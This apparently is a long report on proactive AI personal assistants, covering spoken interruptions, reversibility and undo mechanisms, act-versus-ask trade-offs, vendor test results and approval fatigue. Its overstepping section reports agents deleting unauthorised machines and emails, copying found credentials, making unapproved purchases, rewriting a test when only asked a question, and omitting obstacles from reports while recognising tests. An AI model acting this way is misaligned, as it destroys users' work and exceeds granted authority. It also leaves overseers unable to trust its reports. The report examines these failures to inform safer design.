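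Short messages help with several of these problems. LlamaPIE, an earbud assistant for people who are already in a conversation, whispers only one to three words at a time. An assistant can also split a longer message between speech and a screen. The parent's assistant could say "There's a clash on Thursday. Details are on your phone", which takes about four seconds and lets her read the details later.

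Wording matters too, but gentler phrasing can have drawbacks. In Meck's 2023 experiment with 48 people in a mock-up car, short sentences worked best, while polite phrasing made the assistant seem more intelligent but less natural. Ahire and Rohs suggest replacing the remark about a high heartbeat with something like "Make yourself a cup of tea and relax", which colleagues would take for ordinary friendliness. The person may take it that way too, and not realise that the assistant has detected a problem. Humour doesn't seem to be a reliable way to soften a message either. In a 2023 study by Zargham and colleagues, 50 people saw cartoons of an assistant speaking unasked and ranked the versions without jokes higher.

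Finally, people need a quick way to stop the voice. Participants in the food-ordering experiment had to let Food Genie finish each line because the voice assistants it imitated couldn't handle interruptions. Many newer assistants can, which gives listeners some of the control that readers have. Being able to turn the feature off is just as important. Selland spent several workouts searching through menus on his phone before he found the setting on his watch, and then found that he had to disable Workout Buddy separately for every type of exercise. "Stop" should end the current message immediately, and "Don't speak to me unless I ask" should apply to every situation until the user changes it.

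### When speech is the better choice

The case for speech is strong when someone can't safely look at a screen. A driver has to look away from the road to read a banner, but she can listen to "Your exit is next" while watching the traffic. Schmidt and Braunger (2018) described three situations in a car, such as a long search for a parking space, to 1,550 people in the United States and Germany. People generally preferred an assistant that spoke up with a suggestion to one that said nothing. However, they only imagined these situations, and the study compared speech with silence, not with a dashboard message.

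Listening takes some of a driver's attention. Semmens and colleagues (2019) had an assistant ask 62 drivers on a set route whether now was a good time. They said yes 81 per cent of the time when they were on the correct road and 67 per cent when they had left it. In a later study by other researchers, independent raters watched clips of these moments and judged it safe to talk to the driver in 82 per cent of the cases where the driver had said no. The drivers may have noticed risks that the raters missed, or they may not have wanted to talk. An assistant shouldn't assume that a driver wants to listen just because the road is clear.

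Bérubé and colleagues found the clearest support for speaking unasked in cases of urgent danger, but the evidence they cite is limited. In one study, 15 people looked at illustrated scenarios and ranked an emergency as the most useful, most appropriate and least invasive occasion for an assistant to step in. In another, an assistant warned customers about suspected payment fraud. Customers stopped 29.6 per cent of the payments with the proactive version and 27.3 per cent with a more rigid one. Neither study compared a spoken warning with a written one.

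The stronger argument for speaking in an emergency is practical, because someone who is asleep or in another room won't see a banner. A chime might wake her, but it can't convey that there is smoke in the hall and she should leave by the back door. Brown and Levinson also point out that people drop polite phrasing when speed matters, so nobody takes offence at a stranger who shouts "Watch out!" It would be absurd for an assistant to ask first whether now was a good time. But what it says has to concern the danger. When Mathis and colleagues (2023) had an assistant start unrelated conversations in a simulated automated car, the one clearly bad moment was when an emergency vehicle was approaching.

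A silent banner may be useless to people with poor sight, and speech or vibration may be the only way for them to receive a message at the right time. Many blind people already have their phones read notifications aloud, often through an earphone. They can set the speed, skip to the next item or stop the speech. A new assistant should use those settings instead of adding a second voice with separate settings.

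## Which actions can be undone?

If the parent's assistant moves her dental appointment from Thursday to Friday without asking, she can tell it to move the appointment back, as long as the Thursday slot is still free. She also has to find out before half past three on Thursday, because moving it back won't help her after that.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense and within a known time. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool use by agents, repeats a looser definition used by researchers in automated planning, under which an action is reversible if some series of further actions leads back to the starting point. By that definition, the change of appointment is reversible even if getting the slot back takes three phone calls and a fee. The definition also doesn't require anyone to know that something needs correcting.

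The table applies five tests to some common actions. The entries describe typical cases, and details vary between services.

| Action | Can someone restore the earlier state? | At what cost? | For how long? | Who can do it? | Will the user notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving an email | Yes | Seconds | Usually no limit | The user or the assistant | Perhaps not, if the email needed a reply |
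| Moving a meeting others have seen | The calendar entry, but not always people's plans | A few minutes for everyone invited | Until people rearrange their day | The organiser, if the others agree | Probably, if she checks her calendar |
| Sending a message | Only if nobody has read it | A correction, perhaps some embarrassment | Seconds to days | The sender, if the service allows it | Often only when someone replies |
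| Buying a refundable ticket | The money, but perhaps not the seat on offer before | Some time, sometimes a fee | Until the seller's deadline | The seller, at the buyer's request | Probably, from the receipt |
| Deleting a file | Yes, from a bin or a backup | Seconds from a bin, longer from a backup | Often about 30 days | The user or an administrator | Perhaps not until she needs the file |
| Disclosing a secret | No | – | – | Nobody | Often never |

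An action can pass four of the tests and fail the fifth. Archiving an email is the easiest of these to undo, but if the email was a bill, the parent may not miss it until a reminder arrives with a late fee. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes similar mistakes by an early agent that used a web browser. The agent set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Correcting the date takes seconds, but someone has to notice the error before the dose is missed. The agent also wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, twice. A user can put the labels back only if they know which emails had them.

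*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact opposite, so creating a file can be undone by deleting it. Compensable actions, such as sending a mistaken email, have no exact opposite, but a second action, such as sending a correction, can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, have no remedy or only one that costs too much.

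An action's class can change over time, which a developer who gives each tool one fixed label will miss. The appointment change is reversible on Tuesday evening, while the Thursday slot is empty, but only compensable once the clinic has given the slot to another patient. Even reading can have effects, since opening a link in an email may confirm a booking or end a subscription.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits how far an agent can adapt when plans change, because even a better model can't unsend an email that has arrived. They recommend building an undo function into tools and leaving irreversible steps until last. The parent's assistant could apply the second idea by securing the Friday slot before giving up the Thursday one.

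### Secrets and attention

Nobody can take back information once someone has read it. If the assistant emails the parent's medical details to the school and the school secretary reads them, she will still know them after the message is deleted from both inboxes. The parent can sometimes make leaked information useless, for example by changing a password or getting a new card number, but can't do that with a diagnosis.

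An assistant can also disclose private information during a harmless task. Suppose it asks a clinic to move a user's appointment "because of a meeting about her son's behaviour". She can cancel the change, but the receptionist still knows about her son.

An assistant also can't give back the attention it takes from people, and undoing a mistake usually takes more of it. If the assistant wrongly moves a meeting with six colleagues and then moves it back, each of them has to read two notices. If it wakes someone at three in the morning, it should wait until breakfast to apologize, because an immediate apology could disturb them again.

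The useful protection against both kinds of harm is to limit in advance what the assistant can reveal and whom it can contact. An undo button would mainly give the user false confidence.

### Drafts, delays and snapshots

A draft is the simplest safeguard because nothing has happened yet. The assistant writes the email or fills in the form and leaves the user to send or submit it. However, even a perfect draft email to a clinic is useless if the parent doesn't open it before the cancellation deadline.

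Delayed sending deals with that problem. The assistant queues the finished email, tells her when it will go out, and sends it then unless she cancels. Gmail's "undo send" works this way, holding a message for up to 30 seconds. That is long enough for someone who spots a typo just after pressing send, but not for someone who is in a meeting when her assistant sends an email. For actions she didn't request, the delay has to last until she is likely to look.

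The waiting time also allows for a separate check. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which queuing external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

Snapshots work for things the system can copy, such as files, settings and databases:

1. Before acting, the system saves a copy of whatever it is about to change.
2. It makes the change.
3. If the user objects, it puts the saved copy back.

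Restoring a snapshot can also remove good changes that someone has made since, such as two paragraphs the parent added to a document after the assistant's mistake.

More seriously, the snapshot may cover only part of what changed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that deleting the last few messages from an agent's conversation makes it look as if nothing happened, but does not undo a change to a file or a request already sent. In 25 of 63 audited cases that the paper cites, temporary data left on the model's server after an abandoned attempt also changed a later decision that it should not have affected.

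*AgentRewind* (2026) addresses the mismatch by restoring the agent's conversation and its working environment together. It also keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of an agent's whole long-term memory each time the memory changes, and lets users ask in plain words to restore an earlier version. This could help someone whose assistant has inferred a permission she never meant to give. But restoring a version replaces the entire memory, so she would also lose useful things the assistant had learned since. ChronoMem also isn't designed to undo anything in outside services.

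Restoring a snapshot can even repeat an outside action. Suppose an agent saves a snapshot, pays a bill, and crashes. After restoring the snapshot, it has no record of the payment and pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where such agents go wrong, cites researchers who demonstrated this kind of double payment. A system can avoid the problem by keeping a list of completed outside actions separate from the snapshot and checking it before taking another.

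### Compensating actions

When a system can't restore an outside service from a copy, it can still take a second action that offsets the first. Database researchers developed this method in the 1980s to handle long transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database normally applies either completely or not at all, and a long one can lock records for hours, delaying everyone else who needs them.

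Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of small ones, which other people's transactions can run between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. For an agent booking a trip, this could work as follows:

1. It books a flight and records the confirmation number.
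2. It books a hotel and records that number too.
3. It tries to rent a car, but none is available.
4. It cancels the hotel, using the number in its records.
5. It cancels the flight.

The agent undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The cancellations bring the traveller close to where she started, but the airline may keep a fee, and she may face a higher fare if she books again. Other people can also act between the steps, so someone may have taken the last cheap seat on another flight while she held this one.

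### An early design for undoing a model's actions

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were among the first to build these ideas into a program for language models, called GoEX. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a plan in advance. GoEX therefore carries out the model's action first and lets the user reverse it afterwards.

To undo an action in an outside service, GoEX looks in a table for an action that reverses it. If the table has none, GoEX prompts the model to propose one and later records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a reversal, and they accept that the model may be wrong once. That may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a bank transfer. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions in it.

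For files and databases, GoEX offers two methods. With versioning, it keeps the old state until the user accepts the change, which makes the undo dependable but takes up storage or makes other users of the database wait. With reversal, the model writes a command that should undo its first one, and GoEX tests the pair on a copy:

1. For files, it duplicates the folder. Copying a whole database would be too expensive, so there the model creates a small imitation with the same structure.
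2. It runs the action on the copy, followed by the proposed undo.
3. It compares the result with the original.
4. For a database, it shows the user the outcome before she decides.

A trial run can catch an undo command that restores the wrong file. But the model writes both the command and the test, so if it has misunderstood what the action changes, it may make the same mistake in both. A trial on a copy also can't show how a clinic or an airline will respond. Patil and colleagues suggest that more services should offer "dry runs", in which the service itself shows what would happen without changing anything.

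When an action can't be undone, GoEX tries to limit the damage. A user might let the model read her email but not send any, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the model access to her bank account. GoEX decides which accounts to open by searching the user's request for the name of a service. An assistant that acts unasked has no request to search, so it would need standing permissions instead. The paper describes a design but reports no test results, including how often the undo commands worked.

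### What happened when researchers tested recovery

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to groups of language-model agents that plan together. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) left less of the recovery to the model. RAC records every tool call. If a call fails, RAC tries again when the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, ordinary code goes through the record backwards and runs an opposite action for each step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".

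Perera and colleagues tested this on tasks whose instructions didn't mention what might go wrong. In two tasks, the agent had to schedule jobs on machines that broke down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, it had to book flights for three people. The test made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model.

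| System | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Failed group booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with instructions on how to recover | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RAC | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Telling a model to clean up after itself wasn't enough, and a stronger model didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, but every system, including RAC, failed the group booking in all three. Recovery can also be excessive. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits in the permanent-breakdown task, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. These comparisons rest on very few runs, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it.

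RAC's most worrying feature is its assumption that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find an opposite for it. A tool that sends email might have no opposite, so RAC could finish cleaning up and leave a wrong message in someone's inbox. Perera and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and point out that no compensation system can reverse such an action anyway. That is true, but a personal assistant could assume that any tool it doesn't know how to undo has side effects, and ask before using it.

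*POLAR* also objects that some recovery systems let people inspect the undo steps only after the system has acted. One of its examples is STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, which keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and reverses them if a repair makes matters worse. A personal assistant would do better to work out the undo steps before acting, because the user could then see, for example, that cancelling a new Friday appointment won't restore the original one on Thursday.

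Zhai and colleagues tested a more everyday case, in which the user changes her mind while the agent is working. Their agent used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel or publish reports. Partway through, it received a new instruction that conflicted with something it had already done, such as a change from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The figures below are for the main test, with 144 runs of each method.

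| What the agent did | Quality | Completed steps it discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Went back to the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Knew the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Undoing only what conflicts takes much less work than starting again, and the small difference in quality could be due to chance. Both methods still did worse than an agent that knew what the user wanted from the start. So even with a good undo function, asking is still useful before the first step that is hard to undo.

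*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a mistake. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

### Getting the money back

Purchase protection reverses the financial part of a mistake. Meta says that eligible purchases Muse makes through Link, Stripe's payment service, come with free cover for lost or damaged items, refunds if the price drops, free returns and a return guarantee. If Muse orders the wrong size of football boots, the parent may be able to return them for a full refund. She may also have rights to cancel under consumer law.

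The protection doesn't cover what money can't replace. If the boots don't fit, a refund won't get her child onto the pitch on Saturday, and she still has to pack the box and take it to the post office. Nor would a refund help someone with a peanut allergy who has already eaten the meal. The protection also applies only to "eligible" purchases, so some won't qualify. Still, for an ordinary item that nobody needs urgently, a guaranteed return lets the buyer get the money back, though returning the item is tedious.

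### How often are agents' actions irreversible?

In January 2025, OpenAI reported on a trial of Operator without its safeguards. On 100 typical requests, such as purchases and managing email, Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: a wrong medication date, two cases of lost labels, an email to the wrong person and a wrong item in a food delivery.

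Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a much larger sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's service for developers. A tool call is a single use of a tool, for example to edit a file or send a message. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI counted errors and Anthropic counted all actions, correct or not. Anthropic's figure also has limitations. Claude classified the actions, and the researchers couldn't read the underlying data to check its classifications. Claude sometimes couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and each edit counts separately.

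Even if few calls are irreversible, many tasks can include at least one. If a task takes 50 calls and each has a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is about 33 per cent. This treats the calls as independent, although irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of task. A personal assistant that writes to people, books appointments and buys things would probably make a larger share of irreversible calls than a programming agent. Anthropic collected its data before Muse and dots came out, and neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have published a comparable figure for them.

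### When is it cheaper to act than to ask?

Tang and colleagues include the losses caused by wrong or reversed actions in their formula for an assistant's decisions. A made-up example, measured in minutes, shows how much these losses matter.

Suppose an assistant's calendar changes are wrong 5 per cent of the time. The user notices 80 per cent of the errors in time and spends 1 minute undoing each. The others cost her 40 minutes, perhaps because she turns up at the wrong hour. The expected cost of errors per change is:

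0.05 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40) = 0.44 minutes

If an approval request takes half a minute to read and answer, acting without asking takes slightly less time on average. Suppose instead that the assistant sends emails that nobody can recall. If the error rate is again 5 per cent and each error wastes 40 minutes, the expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes per email, so the assistant should ask.

This assumes that asking catches every error. If the user approves some mistakes without spotting them, asking is worth less. For the emails, asking would still be worthwhile if she caught more than a quarter of the errors, because a quarter of 2 minutes is the half-minute that the question takes.

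The result for the calendar is fragile, as the table shows. Each row changes one number in the example.

| What changes | Expected cost of errors | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 minutes | Act |
| She notices every error | 0.05 minutes | Act |
| She notices half of the errors | 1.03 minutes | Ask |
| Undoing an error takes 5 minutes | 0.60 minutes | Ask |
| The assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time | 0.88 minutes | Ask |
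| Six colleagues also lose a minute each when she undoes an error | 0.68 minutes | Ask |

Nearly all of the 0.44 minutes comes from errors that she doesn't notice in time. An instant undo button would save only 0.04 minutes per change, while noticing every error would save 0.39. So a developer would do better to improve the message telling her about a change. If reading that message takes 0.2 minutes and raises the share of errors she notices to 95 per cent, the total time lost falls to about 0.35 minutes.

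The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. With 20 changes a week, an assistant that acts without asking saves her 10 minutes of questions, but she loses an average of 8.8 minutes to errors, for a gain of just over a minute. Those errors include a 40-minute mishap about once every five weeks, and many people would rather answer the questions than risk that.

### Act first, undo later

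Patil and colleagues make the best case for letting an assistant act first and having people judge the result, but they accept that some work, such as an audit report, also needs its process checked.

Their argument works better when the user has asked for something. Someone who orders a cake expects one and will taste it. But the parent didn't ask for a change of appointment, so she isn't expecting a result and has no reason to check for one. A full record of the assistant's actions helps only if she reads it. When the assistant acts first, she doesn't have to answer a question, but she does have to watch for changes she doesn't know about.

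Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback comes late, further changes can build on a mistake. By the time the parent sees the Friday appointment, she may have agreed to work late on Thursday, and a colleague may have planned around that. Moving the appointment back to Thursday would then clash with her work.

Some evidence suggests that people can supervise an agent without approving every step. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they were still paying attention. But these people had started the work themselves, often had it on their screens, and could test the code before anyone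 used it. None of that applies to an assistant that moves an appointment while its user is in a meeting.

If an assistant that acts before asking counts every change the user doesn't undo as a success, it will treat the errors she misses as good decisions and become more confident in the cases she isn't checking. A safer rule would count a change as correct only after she has confirmed it or used the result, for instance by attending a meeting at its new time.

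Acting first makes most sense when the action can be undone, the user will hear about it in time to undo it, and nobody else has to rearrange anything. Filing a newsletter meets all three conditions. Moving the dental appointment could too, if the clinic let the assistant hold both slots for a few hours. The assistant could then write, "I've reserved Friday at ten. The clinic will keep Thursday for you until six this evening."

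## How often do assistants overstep, and do approval requests prevent it?

The parent's assistant could overstep in three ways. It could start a task she didn't want, such as moving the dental appointment when her sister had already agreed to go to the school meeting. If she asked it to move the appointment, it could go beyond that request and move her son's check-up too. Or it could do what she asked without checking with her before an important step, such as accepting a cancellation fee.

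Most published figures cover how often assistants exceed their instructions or fail to ask before acting, because researchers can compare a model's actions with its instructions or with a list of steps that need approval. When an assistant starts a task unprompted, there is no instruction to compare it with, so someone has to find out whether the user would have welcomed it. The longest series of figures comes from OpenAI's system cards, which report the company's safety tests of its own models.

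### Does the assistant ask when it should?

OpenAI launched Operator, its early browser agent, in January 2025 with confirmation prompts before critical actions. Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported how often three agents asked for confirmation when they should have. ChatGPT agent asked 91.0 per cent of the time, the original Operator 90.8 per cent, and a later Operator based on the o3 model 92.1 per cent. OpenAI considers the 91.0 per cent an underimate because the test counted many correct runs as failures. Among the most serious steps, ChatGPT agent asked every time before making a payment or changing who could open a document, and 99.9 per cent of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

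OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for more recent models. The table shows the percentage of times each model asked when it should have.

| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99 | 99 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 99 | 93 |

These five models can reasonably be compared, but it is less clear whether 93 per cent is better than ChatGPT agent's 91, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the tasks and marking stayed the same. The general score barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

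A score of 93 means the model went ahead without asking in 7 of every 100 cases where it should have asked. If an assistant faced 20 such cases a week and did equally well outside the test, it would fail to ask about three times every two weeks.

Needless questions don't lower the scores, so a model that asked before every click would get 100. The scores also measure how well a model follows a policy that OpenAI or a developer supplies. If that policy didn't mention appointments, a model could move the parent's appointment without asking and lose no points.

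OpenAI built dots on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In tests that imitated browsing and office work, OpenAI found the model "significantly less likely" to take harmful steps such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. The company then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, a safety executive explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was slightly worse on a few tests.

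GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents' work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done. He suspects a decline despite the similar scores, because the newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

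OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports on a December 2026 article in which the company acknowledges that fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, and that models can recognise the tests' patterns. But tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about being tested followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

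For dots themselves, OpenAI gave no error rates in its December announcement, which refers readers to a separate system card for the testing.

### Does it stay within the task?

The most detailed tests of whether assistants overstep come from programming, where an agent can easily destroy work that someone else has left in the same folder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports two such tests. One measured how often a model avoided destructive actions. The other required the model, at the end of a long job, to undo its own changes without touching work that a simulated user had done in the meantime.

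| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Kept the user's work | Undid its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 was much better than earlier models at undoing its own changes, but in these deliberately hard cases it still failed to keep the user's work 43 per cent of the time. The test was about reversing an agent's changes, and a model could do well on it without being able to restore a file it had deleted. Mowshowitz is therefore too generous when he takes the result, in his commentary on the GPT-5.5 card, to mean that people can now recover deleted data half the time.

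In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting the user's data 83 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-5.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones in the table, because OpenAI had given the models in earlier cards extra instructions to be careful, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Each model both finished the task correctly and left the user's data alone only 44 per cent of the time.

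Those tests used situations that encouraged the model to overstep. To estimate what happens in ordinary work, OpenAI took records of its own staff using coding agents, cut each one off partway and had a new model continue from there. A second model simulated the replies of outside tools, so the new model's actions couldn't affect real systems. An AI monitor then rated the severity of the new model's next turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

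GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each reached level 3 in one in 10,000 cases (0.01 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says the rate is still low. At one in 10,000, an assistant that took 50 turns a day for one user would do something this serious about once every 200 days. Across a million such users, it would happen 5,000 times a day. Nobody knows whether the rate applies to personal assistants, and OpenAI cautions that its staff use the models differently from how customers do.

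OpenAI's figure is far below the 19.2 per cent in the university study that SmarterArticles described, but OpenAI counted only severe acts and assessed each turn separately.

OpenAI attributes the increase to two traits of GPT-5.6 Sol: it persists longer with a task, and it tends to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The problem can be worse when a system's standing instructions emphasise persistence, so a parent who tells her assistant to "do whatever it takes" to free up Thursday may make it more likely to overstep.

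### What happened in four cases

An OpenAI employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. The model looked in one place and couldn't find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, which the employee had not authorised it to delete. It ended programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It stopped when the employee objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might have been lost.

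In another case from the GPT-5.6 card, a user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files in the cloud, the model searched hidden folders for saved access credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. This achieved what the user wanted, but the user hadn't authorised the method. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether anyone replaced the credentials afterwards.

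In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it began deleting emails in bulk. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. According to her, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did. The agent afterwards described the emails as trashed or archived, so she could probably have recovered them.

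In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find a cheap dozen eggs. The shop already had his card details, and Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. Operator's confirmation prompts were meant to prevent this kind of purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged the mistake.

All four users had started the task, and three had set a limit that the agent should have recognised from their words. Yue's case also shows that a limit can be lost when it is stated only in a conversation. Yue's agent had a clear rule to ask first, but the rule disappeared when the conversation grew too long.

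### What do these figures imply about unwanted starts?

No developer seems to have published how often its consumer assistant starts something unasked, or how many of those starts the user didn't want. A provider would need both numbers to calculate how often its assistant oversteps.

The closest result is in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI sorted the behaviour its monitor had flagged by type and found that GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely than GPT-5.4 to act when the user was only asking questions. For example, a programmer might ask why a test fails and find that the model has rewritten the test. The card gives no rate for this, and the user had at least raised the subject.

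A model can delete the wrong machines even when a user has told it what to delete. There is reason to expect more errors from an assistant that acts unasked, because it must also guess whether the user wants the task at all. If an assistant had acted on every suggestion GPT-5.2 made in the simplest PIRA-Bench set-up, about two-thirds of the tasks it started would have been unwanted.

Product limits, however, can reduce the harm from overstepping. Dots' proactive research is read-only, so many of their bad ideas should lead only to a useless message. To show how well such limits work, a provider could publish three weekly figures per thousand users: how many tasks the assistant started unasked, how many of those tasks changed something outside the conversation, and how many of those changes people reversed or complained about. The last figure would miss changes nobody noticed, so the provider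 would also need to ask a sample of users about specific actions.

### Do people read approval requests?

Asking for approval every time doesn't protect a user who approves without looking. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from older kinds of warnings, and it suggests that they quickly stop paying attention to messages that rarely matter.

In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time someone saw the same warning, and fell further with each repetition. This fading of attention, called habituation, happens without people deciding to ignore the warning, so telling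 them to be more careful is unlikely to prevent it.

Doctors have a similar problem with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often correct. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

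But people don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design and subject can make a large difference. Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. People clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites.

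Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its AI agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Sessions without manual approval, in which users don't answer individual requests, are about twice as common among experienced users.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. Suppose 3 of every 100 requests are wrong. Someone who reads them all carefully approves 97, and someone who taps "yes" every time approves 100. Their approval rates are almost the same, but only the careful reader prevents any mistakes. Researchers would learn more by showing volunteers a few harmless requests that contradict the volunteers' own instructions and counting how many they reject. No published study seems to have done this with a general personal assistant.

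Whether approval works therefore depends on both the assistant and the user:

share of mistakes stopped = share of wrong steps where the assistant asks × share of those requests the user rejects

The rejection rates in this table are invented.

| Assistant asks | User rejects a wrong request | Mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 50% | 47% |
| 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 93% | 80% | 74% |

If people catch only half of the bad requests, making the assistant ask more reliably achieves little compared with helping people recognise bad requests.

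The table is probably optimistic, because it assumes that an assistant is as likely to ask before a wrong step as before a right one. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't ask about machines 5, 6 and 7. A model that wrongly concludes it has permission may not ask for it, so approval requests are most likely to be missing when the user most needs them.

A user can also read an approval request carefully and still miss the error. "Delete machines 5, 6 and 7?" looks routine to someone who doesn't remember the numbers, but the same person would see the problem if the request were "You asked me to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, which I can't find. Delete 5, 6 and 7 instead?" GPT-6.2 tends to omit known obstacles from its reports, so it might leave out the failed search, which the user needs to know about. It would be safer for ordinary software to build the request from the original instruction and the exact action,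 and for the model to add only an explanation.

### Which remedies look most promising?

**Fewer and better placed requests.** Asking less often should slow habituation. A developer can reduce requests by letting the assistant infer what its user would allow, or by setting fixed boundaries within which it doesn't need to ask. Inference relies on the same judgement that failed with the virtual machines. Anthropic set boundaries by confining Claude Code to certain folders and network addresses, and reported in October 2025 that this reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. Boundaries are harder to define for someone's social life than for folders, but an assistant could still write drafts and book refundable appointments without asking, and save its questions for steps that affect other people or are hard to undo.

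The assistant should ask its remaining questions just before the step that matters. If the parent approves "sorting out Thursday" at breakfast, she doesn't yet know about the cancellation fee. Just before booking, the assistant can show her the new time, the fee and what she would give up.

Dialogs and warnings can be designed to make people pay attention. In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs that briefly stopped people from continuing until they had attended to the most important line. In one experiment, participants first got used to a dialog in which that line never mattered. When it later contained critical information, participants who saw the obstructive design were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary one. In a three-week field experiment, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people heeded warnings for longer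 when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

An assistant could use the same idea by having the parent choose the recipient of a sensitive email from a short list instead of tapping "yes". This takes extra effort each time, and people could presumably get used to it too, so it makes sense only for rare and serious steps.

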